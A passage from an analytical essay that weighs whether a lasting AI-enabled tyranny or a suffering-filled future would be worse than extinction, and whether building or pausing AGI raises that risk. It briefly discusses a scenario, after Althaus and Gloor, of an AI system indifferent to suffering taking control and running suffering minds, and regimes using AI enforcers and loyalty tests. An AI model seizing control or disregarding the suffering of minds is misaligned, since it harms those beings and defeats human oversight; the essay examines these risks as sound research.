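Karnofsky describes three ways in which military competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress and take control. The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever arrived first would keep them. If competition continued, he thinks the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings might come to dominate. That outcome could be bad and lasting even if no tyrant chose it. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

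A reader of Forethought's summary raised a similar problem, asking whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection determined which survived. This objection would apply to a world state only if the state split first. The Mongol and Qin empires showed that a state can break up quickly, but a shared and stable set of values would remove one of the main reasons for a split.

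Hanson adds that any power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect it to take billions of years to meet another civilisation. Hanson's point is a good reply to the claim that a regime would be literally eternal, but it hardly affects the comparison with extinction, because a billion years is a thousand times the million-year threshold and the aliens might not restore anyone's freedom.

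Hanson thinks the real danger may come from people trying to prevent lock-in. MacAskill's book recommends limits on competition between cultures and perhaps centuries of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to enforce this could impose its own values permanently. The danger is greater if that power also controls the AI systems that enforce its decisions.

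### Whether cruelty would last as long as the values

A regime could stop being cruel even if it kept its values for a million years. Past totalitarian governments used terror mainly to make people serve them, as Caplan argued, and a ruler with automated soldiers and workers would have much less need to do so. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that he would also have little reason to censor his subjects, since they couldn't threaten him, whatever they believed.

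MacAskill goes further in Forethought's paper and argues that a future dictatorship need not be totalitarian. If the ruler had designed his subjects to support him, he wouldn't need to watch or punish them. Many people would find such a world repulsive, but its inhabitants might enjoy their lives, and then it would be better than extinction even if it lasted forever. In the earlier model, the technology that lowers the hazard rate h could also lower s, the harm done by each year of the regime.

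Miller also doubts that permanent oppression would make sense for the oppressors. One participant in the same discussion offered factory farming as a counterexample, arguing that humans already hold many animals under something like a global totalitarian state and could probably do so permanently. Miller replied that the animals' suffering is only a by-product of making meat, and that people will eventually find a way to grow meat without them. He argued that an AI exploiting human labour should likewise find a more efficient way to do the work, so the real risk would be extinction.

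He may be right, but that depends on technological progress, which a regime might halt to protect its values. It would then be stuck with whatever cruel methods it was using at the time. Even if technology kept advancing, a cruel practice could continue if it was little burden to the rulers and nobody with power objected.

The worst case is a ruler who values cruelty for its own sake. MacAskill thinks someone who becomes a world dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. Automation would not remove the reason for this cruelty, because the cruelty serves no further purpose. An AI successor that preserved such a ruler's values would also preserve his cruelty, whereas a human heir might lose interest in it.

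Much also depends on what the AI systems preserve. If they obey the ruler's current wishes, he can still make the regime milder or harsher, but no one else can change it. If they enforce a fixed code with brutal punishments, the punishments could continue even after the ruler who wrote the code came to regret it or died.

Some of the suffering might come from the methods that keep the regime stable. Finnveden and colleagues warn that repeatedly resetting minds and testing them in staged crises would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that aren't harmed by this treatment. But a regime that cared only about loyalty would have no reason to check whether its systems were harmed, and it might run these tests on billions of copies while its human subjects lived in comfort.

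## How bad the lives must be, and whether intensity can replace duration

The expected-duration model gave each year under a regime a negative value, which assumes that the lives in it, taken together, are worse than no lives. Nobody has measured that value for a totalitarian state, because its citizens can't safely say how they feel. The closest evidence comes from people who escaped and from surveys in freer countries about whether ordinary lives are worth living.

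### Whether oppressed lives are worse than none

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Trajectories of Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction*, asked 300 North Korean defectors in South Korea how satisfied they were with their lives now and how satisfied they had been five years earlier. They averaged 5.30 for the present and 3.46 for the past, compared with 5.91 and 6.18 among 5,089 South Koreans. The defectors appear to be the same group as in Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), *Exploring trajectories of depressive symptoms in North Korean defectors*, who had all entered the South within the previous three years. If so, the 3.46 describes life before they arrived, though some of them may already have been in hiding in China.

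Whether a score of 3.46 is better or worse than nothing depends on the neutral point, the score at which a life stops being worth living. In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill discusses a small British study that asked people to place this point on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. According to Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the result implies that between 5% and 10% of people alive today fall below neutral. About 5% of the world's population rate their lives at 0 or 1 and another 5% at 2, so the neutral point would be around 2.

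If we take all this at face value and assume that the defectors used the same scale, their earlier lives were about 1.5 points above neutral, compared with 4.2 for the South Koreans. A permanent North Korea would then be worth roughly a third as much as a permanent South Korea with the same population. That is an enormous loss, but extinction would be worse because it would lose the remaining third as well.

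I don't put much weight on the neutral point, and neither does MacAskill. The study had only 70 participants, and follow-up interviews with ten people showed that some had misunderstood the question. About half of the answers implied that no position on the ladder was worse than neutral, while a sizable minority implied that a life at the bottom was infinitely bad. Moving the neutral point from 2 to 3.5 would reverse the conclusion about North Korea.

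Other surveys avoid the ladder but have their own problems. One study contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would rather skip what they were doing, as if sleepwalking through it. By this measure, about 12% would skip their whole lives, according to Astral Codex Ten. MacAskill points out that people skipped a similar amount when they looked back on a day that was already over, and that happier people skipped less, which suggests they weren't just impatient for the next thing. Another survey asked Americans directly whether their lives held more suffering or happiness. Sixteen percent said more suffering, 40% said more happiness and 44% said the two were about even. Nine percent wished they had never been born.

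None of these surveys covered people living under totalitarian rule. East Germany comes closest, because the same survey ran there before and after it joined the West. But *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany* (Easterlin and Plagnol, 2008) explains that the 1990 survey took place in June. By then the Wall had been open for seven months and East Germans had voted in a free election, so they could answer without fear, and many had high hopes. The World Database of Happiness nevertheless labels the 1990 figure "socialism". It gives average life satisfaction as 6.57 in 1990 and 6.55 in 2004, but satisfaction dropped sharply in between as the economy broke down, and took until the late 1990s to recover. *Lost in transition* (Easterlin, 2009) found a similar pattern across Eastern Europe, where satisfaction in 2005 was arguably still below its level before the transition.

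These results could mean that political freedom does little for life satisfaction, or that unemployment cancelled its benefits. They could also mean that people had adapted to the old regime. Some adaptation is real, as when someone gets used to an injury and feels better. Some only changes how people use the scale, because they rate their lives against their neighbours' lives. This distortion would be much worse under a permanent world regime, because its subjects would have no better life to compare theirs with and might give ordinary scores to miserable lives. But if the adaptation were real, later generations would suffer less than the first, and each century would do less harm than the one before.

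Defectors can make that comparison, but they aren't typical of the people they left behind. Those who hated the regime most had the strongest reason to leave, which would make their scores too low. But nobody can interview those who starved, died in the camps or were shot at the border. The harm also continues after escape. *Prevalence and Correlates of Depressive Symptoms among North Korean Defectors* reports depressive symptoms in 33% of defectors who had lived in South Korea for an average of four years. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea*, about 15% of defectors admit to suicidal thoughts, three times the South Korean rate. *Wellbeing and national identity in three generations*, a study of Czech and Slovak Holocaust survivors, found that their wellbeing was lower than a comparison group's decades after the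 war.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst lives are. If one person in a hundred is in a camp and everyone else has a life slightly better than nothing, the total is negative only if a prisoner's life is more than 99 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. Torture might well be that bad. For Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of the population in under four years, the total would be negative on almost any assumptions. But a lasting regime could hardly keep killing at that rate unless it also replaced the people it killed.

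### Freedom and dignity apart from wellbeing

Satisfaction may be the wrong thing to measure. Many people think a slave's life has gone badly even if he is content with it.

On one view, life is good in itself, so even a slave's life has some value. Lee argues against this in *The Neutrality of Life*. If life itself adds value for as long as it lasts, then a long enough life without pleasure, knowledge or any other good would be better than a good human life. We could avoid that result by supposing that most of the value comes at the start, but then a very short life of pure suffering could be worth living. Lee concludes that life itself is neutral and that the goods in it make it worth living.

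If Lee is right, mere survival under a tyranny has no value, so the subjects' lives are worth living only if they contain something good, such as friendship or love. Losing freedom removes one good and brings a life closer to zero. It can take a life below zero only if being unfree is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh everything good that remains. Hook's view of life without freedom depends on this stronger claim.

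Defectors do value freedom highly. In an annual survey described in Blue Roof Politics' *North Korean Defectors Happy in the South*, 41.5% chose "living free" as a source of satisfaction, more than chose any other answer. Many had risked death to escape, but people can do that without preferring death to staying. On the rough figures above, escaping raised a defector's life from about 1.5 points above neutral to 3.3. Someone who would live equally long either way could accept up to about a 55% risk of death for that improvement, even though staying was better than dying.

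Many views also give weight to consent, which counts against extinction as well as tyranny. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, argues that a way of going extinct can be better or worse depending on whether people suffer, whether they consent, and whether the decision is legitimate and reversible. In one scenario, a small group painlessly gasses all of humanity without their consent. Someone who objects to tyranny because it overrides people's choices has the same reason to object to this, even if the group acted to prevent a tyranny.

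If life under a long oppression is still worth living, then the longer it lasts, the better it is compared with extinction, as in the earlier model. But people could have lived those years in freedom, so the oppression might still be among the worst things that could happen.

### Suffering that persists without a ruler

Some of the stronger candidates for a world worse than nothing involve no tyrant. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor judge the scale of risks of vast suffering, or s-risks, relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. An s-risk need not make the future worse than extinction. In one of their examples, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, so the added suffering is vast but affects only one being in ten billion.

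DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. Agential s-risks come from beings who intend harm, such as a sadistic dictator. Natural s-risks involve suffering that occurs without anyone's intervention, as it does among wild animals. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing other goals, and they show most clearly how a terrible world could last without anyone wanting it.

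The s-risk researcher Baumann (2017) uses factory farming as his main precedent. Most people don't approve of animal suffering, but they want cheap meat, and technology makes it possible to supply it by raising animals in terrible conditions. According to official records cited in the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, workers at American slaughter plants scalded about 440,000 chickens alive in 2019. Presumably nobody wanted this, but preventing it would have slowed the line.

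Experts disagree about whether such lives are worse than none. MacAskill notes that Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who wrote a book together on farm animal welfare, disagree about whether most chickens raised for meat have lives worth living. Norwood thinks they do, which MacAskill says puts him in a small minority.

Few of the forces that have ended tyrannies threaten a system like this. It has no leader whose death could change it, and the animals can't revolt. Competition helps preserve it, because a farmer who spends more on his animals has to charge more than his rivals. Foreign countries that farm the same way don't threaten it. Automation removes the workers who might refuse to take part. The system can still end if people's values change or, as Baumann and Miller both suggest, if people learn to grow meat without animals. An incidental s-risk may therefore be easier to end than a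 tyranny, since nobody is committed to the suffering. But someone with power has to care enough to look for an alternative, or the alternative has to be cheaper.

Baumann worries that people will repeat this with artificial minds. Such minds might be economically useful and exist in huge numbers, and we have no reliable way to tell whether they can suffer. They might also be so unlike us that we would struggle to sympathise with them.

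Althaus and Gloor consider what would happen if an AI system with no concern for suffering took control. It might build worker robots or simulate Earth's history for science, and it would accept any suffering in the minds involved for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Conflict is another danger, because a ruthless faction could threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one.

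Each of these scenarios is speculative, but Althaus and Gloor argue that the chance of at least one happening could be fairly high. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give a combined chance of about 18%. The scenarios probably aren't independent, though, since many require digital minds that can suffer. Althaus and Gloor admit that indifferent systems could also create happy minds by accident. They expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering on average, if extreme happiness counts as much as extreme suffering. They are less sure about the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and extremely good outcomes.

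### Many fast minds in place of many years

Calendar years are a poor measure of how much suffering a period contains. If a million digital minds run at 1,000 times human speed for one year, together they experience a billion subjective years. Each of these minds could experience an hour of pain in 3.6 seconds of clock time.

The eight billion people alive today together live through a billion years of experience in about six and a half weeks. A tyranny that ruled eight billion people for a thousand years would involve eight trillion years of experience. Eight billion digital minds running a thousand times as fast as human minds would match that total in one calendar year, and a million of them would take 8,000 years.

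With enough minds, though, a short period of suffering could outweigh a very long good future. In the earlier example, a regime had to be expected to last a million years to be worse than extinction. Suppose the free civilisation has eight billion people, and each subjective year of a digital victim's life is as bad as a year of a free person's life is good. With eight billion victims running at 1,000 times human speed, the threshold falls to 1,000 years, and with eight trillion at the same speed, it falls to one year.

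The free civilisation might also run digital minds, however. If it had as many happy ones as the bad world had miserable ones, at the same speed, the threshold would go back up to a million years. Running minds faster also doesn't increase the suffering a given computer can produce, because one mind at 1,000 times human speed needs roughly as much computation as 1,000 minds at normal speed. The total depends on how much computing power is used to run suffering minds and for how long.

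A mind that runs faster than a human one would experience a longer wait for an abuse to end. Human institutions can take ten years to notice an abuse and ban it. In that time, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have had writing. The episode would hardly be permanent for the civilisation, and the causes of collapse that end human regimes could still apply to it, but they would come far too late for the victims.

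All of this assumes that digital minds can be conscious. Baumann says most experts think this is possible in principle, though he treats it as far from certain. It is also unclear whether a million identical copies in identical states have a million experiences or one. If they have only one, making identical copies of a victim would not add to the total suffering.

### Whether any good can outweigh the worst suffering

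The calculations so far assume that enough good years can make up for any number of bad ones. Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings. If none could, duration would not affect the comparison. A future with that much suffering would be worse than extinction even if the suffering lasted a day and a billion wonderful years followed.

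Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a related position by considering when we may put people at risk. It seems right to drive an injured stranger to hospital a little too fast, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them just to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls more intense pleasure a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad, and he thinks the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist may be another example. If so, future happiness is a poor justification for exposing anyone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. He stops well short of recommending extinction, concluding that efforts to prevent it should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

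An obvious objection to the strict view is that it makes extinction better than a free and flourishing civilisation, as well as better than a tyranny. Any realistic long future will include some people who die in agony, and the strict view holds that no good can outweigh that. A few philosophers accept something close to this conclusion. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses David Benatar's view that human lives are not worth starting. Others could reply, as Vinding's example suggests, that only suffering on a vast scale is impossible to outweigh.

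The main reply to both versions is a chain of small steps that starts with one person in agony for a year. A thousand people in very slightly milder pain seems worse, and a million in pain slightly milder than that seems worse again. After enough steps we reach an enormous number of people with mild headaches, which by this reasoning is worse than the original agony. But most people think enough happiness could outweigh the headaches. If it can, it can outweigh the agony too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step a tiny difference in intensity matters more than any difference in numbers.

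That is awkward to say, but the chain also implies that enough headaches would be worse than ten billion people in lifelong torment. Many people would sooner give up one of the steps than believe that.

A more moderate view gives suffering extra weight without making it infinitely important. Althaus and Gloor call this weight a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness of equal intensity, the million-year threshold above falls to 10,000 years. Duration still matters on this view, but a regime doesn't have to last nearly as long.

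### How people judge duration

Health economists face a similar problem when they value illnesses. They usually multiply the quality of a state of health by the number of years someone spends in it, so a state that is better than death for one year is also better than death for fifty. But in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) asked health professionals about imaginary periods in poor health, and found that more of them preferred immediate death as the periods got longer. They called the point at which a person's preference changed the "maximal endurable time".

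In *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024) looked for such turning points among 90 economics students in Spain. The students compared spending 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 more years in each of seven states of health. 48% had a turning point for at least one state when they chose between pairs of options, and 71% did when they ranked all five durations. The turning points were mostly for states of moderate severity. Hardly anyone had one for the worst states, which included being confined to bed in extreme pain, because these seemed worse than death from the start.

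The size of the effect varies between studies. *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration* (Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues, 2007) found it in 28% of 123 Dutch respondents. *The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and found that those without a religion judged more states to be worse than death as the duration increased. Experience may also matter. In a German study of 159 people by Weyler and Gandjour (2011), those who had suffered from depression were more likely than others to set a limit on how long they could endure it.

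Something like this could apply to oppression. A person might accept five years under a dictator but not fifty, in which case each year does more harm than the last, contrary to the simple model. But the limit applies to a single life. Even if a regime lasts a thousand years, nobody with a normal lifespan spends more than about a century under it, so the effect would stop growing after the first few generations. If the subjects as well as the ruler stopped ageing, or were digital minds, a single victim could live past any limit.

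When people look back on an experience, they often make the opposite mistake and ignore how long it lasted. Psychologists call this duration neglect. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. People's memories of a regime may likewise depend more on its worst moments and how it ended than on how many years they lived under it, which is another reason to be careful with defectors' ratings.

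People also tend to overlook duration when they think about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of his war that kills 99%. They asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Among the British participants who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, just 23% chose the second difference, as Parfit had.

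More people chose the second difference when the researchers drew attention to the future. When participants were reminded that survivors could go on to a long future and that extinction would rule this out, 50% chose it. When they were told that this long future would be free of war, crime and depression, 77% did. The figures were lower in an American sample, at 19% with no prompt, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the description of a better future. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their top priority, 86% agreed with Parfit without any prompt.

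Most people therefore don't initially assume that a recovered future outweighs the harm before it, though many accept this once they think about what that future might hold. None of the experiments described a bad future, so we can't infer from them how many people would prefer extinction to a lasting tyranny. But in a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51). On average, these participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

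## Worst-case rules applied to building or pausing AI

Building AGI could lead to human extinction, or to a tyranny that AI helps to keep in power. Pausing its development might avoid both, but governments might need constant surveillance or a powerful world authority to enforce the pause, and a tyrant could take those over. Someone who most fears a permanent tyranny could therefore argue for either building or pausing. Which they should choose depends partly on how likely each is to produce such a tyranny and on how their decision rule accounts for the length of time a tyranny lasts.

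### What each rule does with duration

Maximin compares only the worst cases, so a tyranny's expected duration doesn't affect the choice. Suppose one world regime has a 2% chance of falling each year and another has a one-in-a-million chance. The first would last 50 years on average and the second a million years. But either could survive until civilisation ends, so they have the same worst case. Under maximin, making a tyranny easier to overthrow has no value unless it makes permanence strictly impossible.

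Maximin therefore gives little guidance on whether to build or pause AI. A permanent tyranny is possible whether people build AGI or pause, since someone might still build it in secret or after the pause ends. Maximin ranks the two options equally, however unlikely the worst case is under one of them.

Expected value takes into account every length of time a totalitarian or suffering-filled world might last, weighted by its probability. As in the earlier model, a small chance that such a world lasts extremely long can determine the result, but only if the chance and the harm are large enough.

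Another rule is to minimise the chance of the worst outcome. If that outcome is a permanent tyranny, only the probability of permanent tyranny matters. The probability of extinction is irrelevant, and so is the probability of a tyranny that eventually ends, whether it lasts fifty years or a hundred thousand.

All this assumes that a permanent tyranny is worse than extinction. If life under it would be worth living, extinction is the worst outcome. Maximin still produces a tie, and minimising the chance of the worst outcome means choosing whichever option is less likely to kill everyone.

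### An illustrative comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI brings a 2% chance of a world tyranny, and that one in ten of those tyrannies would be permanent. The chance that building leads to a permanent tyranny is then 0.2%. Suppose also that pausing brings a 4% chance of a world tyranny, because of the powers governments need to enforce a pause. Pausing is less likely to lead to a permanent tyranny only if fewer than one in twenty of its tyrannies would be permanent, since a twentieth of 4% is 0.2%.

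Pausing could pass this test and still lead to more years of tyranny overall. Suppose civilisation can expect another million years, one in 25 tyrannies that follow a pause is permanent, and each of the others lasts 100,000 years. Pausing then has a 0.16% chance of permanent tyranny, but the expected time under tyranny is about 5,400 years, compared with about 2,000 if people build AI and the temporary tyrannies last only 50 years each. A rule based only on permanence would still favour the pause.

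Expected value also depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose that this risk is 10% for building AI and 5% for pausing, that temporary tyrannies last 50 years in both cases, and that every other outcome is a good future lasting a million years. The table shows how many of the tyrannies that follow a pause would have to be permanent for building to be the better choice.

| How bad a year of tyranny is, compared with how good a good year is | Share of the pause's tyrannies that must be permanent for building to be better |
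|---|---|
| equally bad | more than about 67% |
| 10 times | more than about 16% |
| 100 times | more than about 6% |
| 1,000 times | more than about 5% |

In the top row, halving the risk of extinction matters far more than the extra tyranny. As tyranny gets worse, the threshold falls towards one in twenty, so expected value and the rule about permanence converge. People can mostly ignore how long tyrannies under a pause would last if they think a permanent tyranny would be merely bad, but not if they expect something close to universal torment.

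### Caplan's warning and the published estimates

Caplan draws on history to warn against using world government to manage global risks. He wrote at Econlib that one of the main lessons of totalitarianism is that people underrate moderation and inaction, and that many problems that seemed intolerable at the time turned out to be better than the alternative. This is a good reason to distrust drastic solutions, but it is weaker if the problem might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn that inaction had been a mistake.

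Besides his 5% estimate for a thousand-year world tyranny, he gave conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one.

These figures can't show how dangerous a world authority would be if democracies set it up to control AI. The 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism with a world government is 250 times the 0.1% chance without one, but the 0.1% is low almost by definition, because a world totalitarian government would normally abolish other countries itself. The 25% covers both worlds where a tyrant conquered everyone and worlds where countries united peacefully.

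The 80,000 Hours estimate multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime, a 25% chance that someone tries, and the 5% chance of success mentioned earlier. The result is about 0.3%, which the organisation describes as below 1%. If the chance of success were 50%, the result would be about 3%.

If the risk is constant, Caplan's 5% works out at about 0.5% per century, which is closer to the 80,000 Hours estimate than it first appears. However, only the 80,000 Hours estimate is about indefinite rule.

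In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus is more worried about regimes that control only part of the future. He cites the 80,000 Hours figure as about 1 in 30,000, far below the organisation's current figure. He thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial share of the universe and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely. He also doubts that other countries would reliably resist such a regime, because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. A rule that covers only permanent world tyranny would leave out such a regime, though an expected-value calculation would include it.

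These estimates can suggest how large the risk of lasting tyranny is, but none of them compares building AI with pausing it, so they don't show which choice makes the risk smaller.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the best-known case for the powers that Caplan fears. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people would have no way to put it back.

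The remedy depends on the kind of black ball. If anyone could destroy a city with materials from a shop, deterrence would fail, because a few people want to cause destruction whatever happens to them. Police would have to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack in preparation. If the technology instead gave governments an incentive to strike first or to race one another, surveillance at home wouldn't help, and the world would need an authority that could restrain states.

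Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

He also thought that waiting for an emergency might be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he accepted that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch the rest on. He suggested requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it. He also argued that building it carefully in calm times might carry less risk of tyranny than building it hastily during a crisis.

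Bostrom gave one reason in favour of the powers of a global surveillance state and said he wasn't weighing all the reasons against them. Among those he listed was the risk that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. Readers often take him to be recommending such a state, which 80,000 Hours considers a misreading.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis undermines the usual link between political liberty and technological progress. If progress might destroy civilisation, the fact that liberty promotes progress becomes a reason to restrict liberty. This is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that civilisation-destroying technologies are impossible.

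A world authority could also lower the risk of extinction. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations predict that humanity will eventually unite under a "world system of governance", and that this would make extinction much less likely. The phrase covers any global institutions that settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers, and does not require a single government with its own army. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government. For a pause on AI, the question is how much of a world authority's power governments would need.

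### How governments would enforce a pause

Calls to slow AI development multiplied in the second half of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wanted superintelligence banned outright, without waiting for another warning shot. The Future Society's *Research and Insights* reports that thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by November. It recommends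 that they start by agreeing on rules they can verify.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition of countries control AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions before stronger measures. Countries could begin with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement. The treaty has no fixed end date because it is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

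Controlling chips mostly involves monitoring hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to locate AI hardware, check that known hardware isn't running a large training job, and confirm that safety test results are authentic. Inspectors could do much of this at data centres without monitoring the public.

Restricting AI research requires monitoring people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that limits on computing power alone would leave developers free to improve their data and algorithms. It considers an agreement under which inspectors would monitor some research and countries would ban other research.

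In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but governments would find it hard to tell by how much. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no such project existed would be "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips.

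*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, argues that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, though it describes this conclusion as uncertain. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to train advanced AI, so enforcement has to cover more people every year. Even if a hardware ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. The essay compares countries that ignored the ban to tax havens, which persist because each profits from undercutting the rest, and predicts that AI would be far more profitable.

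Other critics doubt that governments would get even that far. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze unless it could confirm that the other was honouring it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But more reliable brakes would also be more useful to anyone who seized control of them.

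A government could also misuse such powers without becoming totalitarian. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) warns that claims about national security tend to favour the state over individual rights. Its example is encryption, which the American government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep from civilians so that it could continue spying.

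Building AI has dangers of the same kind. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy as private groups with AGI grow stronger. A pause that prevented anyone from having AGI would hold off both, so a comparison of building and pausing should include these dangers as well as the powers needed to enforce a pause.

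### Whether a tyranny without AGI would be shorter-lived

A tyranny that grew out of a pause would face many of the usual dangers if it had no AGI. The ruler would age, his soldiers might refuse orders, and his successors might lose interest in cruelty. If such regimes kept ending at the historical rate of about 1.2% per year, or 0.4% excluding the two foreign conquests, its expected lifespan would be very roughly 80 to 245 years, which is far from permanent.

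However, the regime might still develop AGI. A tyrant who captured the body enforcing the pause would control its inspectors and perhaps most of the world's advanced chips. He could exempt himself from the ban while enforcing it on everyone else. His regime would then need to last only until it had the technology to last longer, an idea MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tyranny without AGI is never permanent and that one in ten of those that obtain AGI becomes permanent, the same share as if AGI is built. Then fewer than one in twenty of the tyrannies that arise during a pause become permanent only if fewer than half of them obtain AGI before they fall. For that to happen, the average wait for AGI would have to be more than about 80 years if regimes fall at 1.2% per year, or more than about 245 years if they fall at 0.4% per year.

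It's hard to believe that most tyrants would wait so long. They would have some reason to, since an AGI they couldn't control would threaten them too, and a ruler without rivals would have no need to hurry. But AGI could give them loyal soldiers and perhaps a longer life, and most of the knowledge needed to build it would survive a pause. So the claim that a tyranny without AGI would be short-lived is much better supported than the claim that a tyranny arising from a pause would be short-lived.

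People who distrust a pause also argue that governments extend emergency measures. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the moratorium on nuclear energy that Germany declared after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. The essay predicts that a pause on AI would continue by default if developers had to prove that their systems are safe, because nobody knows how to do so. It estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

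Some temporary bans end and others become permanent, as the essay acknowledges. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a lasting treaty. But a ban that outlives its purpose isn't a tyranny. The test ban has lasted more than sixty years, and no one has used it to seize global power.

The extension of a ruler's own powers is more worrying. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years, but the parliament he controlled renewed it. Syria's government kept a state of emergency from 1963 to 2011. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years, and the Syrian one fell in 2024, so these cases suggest that extended powers can help turn a government into a tyranny and keep it going for decades, but not that they make it permanent. In the example,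 extended powers mainly affect the 4% chance that a pause leads to tyranny, while access to AGI mainly affects how many of those tyrannies would last.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and adding sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date unless someone renews them. The Enabling Act had a sunset clause, but it failed because the people who decided on renewal answered to Hitler, who held the powers. A sunset clause therefore depends on the independence of the body that applies it.

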